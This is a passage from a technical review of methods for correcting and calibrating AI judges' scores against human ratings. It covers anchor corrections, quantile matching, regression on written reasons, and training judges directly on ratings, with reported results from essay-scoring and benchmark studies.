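The standard deviation of the human marks was about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human mark would have produced a typical error of about 180. The uncorrected judges did slightly worse than this baseline, and the best correction did 14 percent better than the baseline.

More anchors would hardly help, because the correlation sets a limit. The smallest typical error that a linear correction can reach is

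(standard deviation of h) · √(1 − ρ²).

With a standard deviation of 180 and the judges' average correlation of 0.515, this comes to 154 points, the same as with 100 anchors. Part of the remaining error may be due to the human marks, which come from websites that correct practice essays. The collection includes no information on how reliable the markers were.

A similar calculation explains the poor result for quantile matching. Sunkavalli attributes it to overfitting, but the method also forces the corrected scores to have the full human spread. When the two spreads are equal, the typical error is

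(standard deviation of h) · √(2(1 − ρ)),

or 177 points here, even with unlimited anchors.

We can also work out how many anchors a constant correction needs. If the error that remains after a perfect correction is s, then n anchors determine the constant only to within about s/√n. This raises the typical error to

s · √(1 + 1/n).

With s = 159, the formula gives 167, 162 and 160 points for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, matching the table. The correction helps on average only if the judge's bias is larger than s/√n. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too low, so almost any number of anchors would help. Llama 3.3 was only 30 points too high, so correcting it with fewer than about 28 anchors would tend to make its marks worse.

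This may explain why *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no reliable improvement from linear corrections with fewer than about 40 anchors. Putting the same human-rated items into the judge's prompt as examples worked better.

Correcting the average doesn't make individual marks safe to use. Measured against the human reference with a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all the Brazilian essays. A constant correction with 100 anchors lowered this share to 10 percent, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16 percent, so about one essay in four was still misclassified.

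Results are much better for averages over many essays. Without a correction, the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would look like a 133-point drop in students' performance. Fitting a separate constant for each version with 100 anchors removed the drop to within about 13 points. A school can detect such a change by having both versions mark the same 20 essays. This test detected four of the five version shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but the fifth, the 19-point Opus shift, required about 100 essays.

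### Quantile matching on five-point ratings

Quantile matching did much better in the comparison of 17 corrections by Subasic and colleagues, which used ratings from 1 to 5. Their version, streaming quantile matching, updates the two distributions after each new anchor, and they ranked it first. These are medians over the collections and judges:

| Measure | Raw scores | Streaming quantile matching | Best of the other methods |
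|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Exact matches with human rating | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Distance between score distributions | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The raw scores in the table are derived from the reported percentage improvements. The last row shows the average distance the scores would have to move to turn the judge's distribution into the human one. Quantile matching does best on this measure, as expected, because it is designed to make that distance small. On the other two measures, it does about as well as the best alternatives.

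Linear correction is therefore better for keeping errors on individual answers small. Estimating what share of a large collection people would rate 4 or higher requires scores with the right spread, so quantile matching is better for that purpose.

Here too, the first few anchors gave most of the benefit. For methods fitted once on a fixed set of anchors, going from 10 to 100 percent of the available anchors lowered the mean absolute error by only 4.3 percent. The choice of dataset mattered more than the number of anchors. Every method did poorly on BiGGen Bench, which has separate scoring criteria for each item. A judge may be too strict under one set of criteria and too lenient under the next, and a single formula can't correct both.

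Correction also brought cheaper judges closer to expensive ones. Averaged over all methods, it reduced the gap in mean absolute error between GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5 by 84 percent, to 0.02 points. Four smaller judges gained less, and for one the gap widened, possibly because a fifth of its outputs were unreadable.

### What an order-preserving correction cannot change

None of the formulas above can reorder answers or break ties, as long as any linear or logistic correction has a positive slope.

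Suppose people rate three answers 4, 2 and 5, while the judge scores them 3, 4 and 4. No order-preserving formula can put the first answer above the second, or separate the second from the third. Isotonic regression, which finds the order-preserving formula with the smallest squared error, would give all three answers the average human rating of 3.67, so the adjusted scores would not show which answer is better.

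A correction can also push scores together at the end of the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct three AI judges that scored medical diagnoses more harshly than experts did. The correction, fitted on about 300 expert scores, reduced the average difference between the judges' and experts' scores to zero. But it also compressed the range of the judges' scores, because it raised them and could not raise any above the maximum of 5.

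### Rescaling and new information in the essay study

Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, not model capacity, limits zero-shot essay scoring. They base this on a correction that uses three models' marks and the length of the essay. First they fit a continuous score

s = β₀ + β₁ · (mean mark of the three best models) + β₂ · log(number of words)

to the human marks of the anchor essays. Then they choose cut-points, starting from those that reproduce the human distribution and moving them one at a time to raise QWK. In one case, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3. The formula gave it 3.68, which lay above three cut-points, so its corrected mark was 4. The human mark was 5.

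They also tested the parts of this method separately. The table shows the QWK on the remaining essays, averaged over 40 random choices of anchors.

| Method | 25 anchors | 100 anchors | 400 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, no correction | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Mean of three models with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Length alone with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
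| Three models and length with cut-points | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

(The first row changes because the anchors also determine which model counts as the best.)

Correcting the best model's marks with 100 anchors made them worse. The marks were almost all 2, 3 or 4, so the cut-points could only relabel whole groups. Relabelling 4s as 5s, for example, catches more of the excellent essays but also promotes many that deserve a 4. The correction raised the share of 5s and 6s recognised from 9 to 53 percent, but it also raised the share of errors of two points or more from 6.6 to 19.6 percent.

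Averaging the scores of three models and correcting the mean raised QWK from 0.575 to 0.621. Adding length raised it to 0.758, three quarters of the total gain. The first step does more than rescale the scores, because averaging three models adds information and produces scores between whole numbers.

Rescaling alone could not have closed the gap for most models, because QWK can't be higher than the ordinary correlation between the two sets of marks. The median model had a QWK of 0.48 and a rank correlation of 0.53. If its ordinary correlation was similar, a perfect linear correction would have added only about 0.05. Claude Fable 5.1's QWK of 0.748 on its 50 essays, without any correction, also contradicts the conclusion.

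The full method, which still included calibration, recognised 71 percent of the 5s and 6s and made errors of two points or more on only 3.2 percent of essays. It could do this because the combined score ranked the essays more accurately and had finer steps, which allowed more precise cut-points.

It is unclear whether length deserves so much weight. A longer essay may develop its argument more fully, but the raters may also have rewarded length for its own sake, in which case a correction fitted to their marks would reproduce that preference. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions with serious consequences, but recommend it as a baseline for measuring how much a judge adds.

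The full method also mostly worked on new essay topics. When the researchers fitted it on six topics and tested it on the seventh, it averaged 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the best uncorrected model. It did worse than the uncorrected model only on a topic about car-free cities, scoring 0.63 against 0.70. Those essays were the longest in the sample, and the relation between length and marks in the other topics didn't hold for them.

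### Regression on the judge's written reasons

The judge's own assessment is another source of information that its score may not fully reflect. Two answers may both get a 4 although the judge's comments mention a factual error in only one of them. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, turned the written assessment e into a list of numbers φ(e), taken from the last layer of the judge's own network, and predicted the human score with

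ĥ = θ · φ(e) + wj + c.

The weights θ, w and c minimise the squared error on human-scored answers, plus a penalty that keeps the weights small. This formula can reorder answers and separate ties, which a formula based on j alone can't.

They tested it with two small judges, using a tenth of each training collection, or about 860 rated summaries and 2,000 rated chatbot answers. The table shows the mean squared error and rank correlation before and after the correction. It also shows the mean squared error from giving every answer the average human rating.

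| Ratings and judge | Judge's score | Regression | Constant guess | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (7 points), Prometheus | 6.35 | 2.63 | 2.87 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 0.21 → 0.18 |
| Chatbot answers (5 points), Prometheus | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 0.15 → 0.24 |
| Chatbot answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 0.19 → 0.24 |

The regression cut the error by more than a third in every case, but the constant guess achieved 77 to 93 percent of that reduction. The regression's error was only 6 to 12 percent lower than that of the constant guess. The rank correlations are a better test of whether the written reasons added information. They rose for chatbot answers and fell slightly for summaries, so the reasons helped only with the chatbot answers.

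The clearest gain came from comparing answers. Sahoo and colleagues trained a regression to predict the better of two answers from the difference between the judge's assessments, using pairs where one answer contains a deliberate error. Accuracy rose from 65 to 78 percent for Prometheus and from 62 to 80 percent for Llama. The training and test pairs came from the same collection, so the regression may have partly learned to recognise how the collection's creators inserted errors. The journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), reports that the method is competitive with fine-tuning the judge.

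### Self-ratings from 160 prompts

If a model can already judge quality but doesn't express it well on a given scale, a little training might be enough to bring it out. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested this idea by having a model predict how GPT-5.4 would score the model's own answers. The scores ran from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers measured success by

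(1 − mean absolute error / 9)²,

so a perfect prediction gives 1 and an average error of 2 points gives about 0.6.

Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.63 on prompts from HelpSteer2, with a few format examples in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability is largely present already, since random guessing would do worse. But a model that always predicted the most typical scores would also beat random guessing, without judging the answers. The untrained model did better on answers with middling scores than on very good or very bad ones, which is also what always predicting typical scores would produce.

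The training alternates two steps:

1. The model answers prompts and predicts its scores. Reinforcement learning rewards both good answers and accurate predictions.
2. The software replaces the predicted scores with GPT-5.4's actual scores and trains the model on those numbers alone, leaving the text of the answers out of the loss. It selects examples from the whole range of scores, so that the model can't do well by always predicting the middle.

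After 15 rounds of training on the same 160 prompts, the result on HelpSteer2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts. The trained model was also accurate at both ends of the range, which a model that always guessed the same score could not be. The same training raised Llama 3 8B's result from 0.50 to 0.75.

The training used 160 prompts but required at least 2,400 scored answers, because the model wrote new answers in every round and GPT-5.4 scored them. Scoring that many answers is easy with an AI judge but would be a lot of work for human raters.

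The training signal also came entirely from GPT-5.4. The predictions became more accurate for two other AI judges too (from 0.59 to 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.65 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), so the model evidently learned something that these judges have in common. The study did not test whether people would give the same scores.

### Training directly on ratings

With many ratings available, a developer can train the judge itself. Ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to this, because it treats scores as unrelated words. If the correct score is 1, it penalises a prediction of 5 no more than a prediction of 2. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, instead penalise the squared distance between the expected score and the reference rating y:

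loss = λ(Σ k · p(k) − y)² − log p(reasoning and score).

The second term trains the model to write an assessment and a score. Unlike the pairwise rewards of J1 or PaTaRM, this loss changes when a constant is added to every score, so it determines their overall level. It also pushes the model towards the average rating of similar answers, which a calibrated judge should output.

Chiang and colleagues trained a model on about 100,000 answers, each with a written assessment and a rating from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had produced the answers, assessments and ratings. On this training data, the model's typical error was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's assessment before rating an answer, but 0.63 points when it had to write its own. The researchers therefore had this first model write new assessments, paired them with the original ratings, and trained a second model from scratch on the result. The second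 model's typical error on its training data was 0.45 points, whether it used the first model's assessments or wrote its own.

For Mistral 7B, this method reached an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference ratings on four tests, compared with 0.557 for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from using the model's own assessments and taking the expected score as the output, which together gave a correlation of 0.617 without the squared error.

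Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, replaced this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several assessments of the same answer, and those that lead to an expected score closer to the reference earn a higher reward. Two assessments that both end in the correct score of 5 would earn the same exact-match reward, but under REAL they can earn different rewards if one gives the 5 a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8. In their tests with Mistral 7B, the average correlation was 0.632 for TRACT, 0.641 after further training with the exact-match reward, and 0.679 with REAL.

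The results for a larger model, Qwen3 32B, show how much of this carries over. Each cell gives the ordinary correlation followed by the rank correlation. Feedback Bench resembles the training data more closely than the other three tests do.

| Test | Before training | Squared-error fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.92 |
| FLASK | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.59 |
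| Vicuna Bench | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| MT Bench | 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.69 |

REAL greatly improved both correlations on Feedback Bench and MT Bench. On FLASK, the rank correlation fell slightly. On Vicuna Bench, it rose by only 0.03, while the ordinary correlation rose by 0.14. On those last two tests, training seems to have improved the spacing of the scores more than their order.

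With the smaller Mistral model, REAL had a mean absolute error of 0.70 points over the four tests, compared with 0.81 for TRACT. That is still large on a scale from 1 to 5 for a model trained on 100,000 ratings. If part of the error on a new task is a constant offset, a few dozen labelled examples could remove that part, but they could not correct the model's disagreements with the raters about individual answers.
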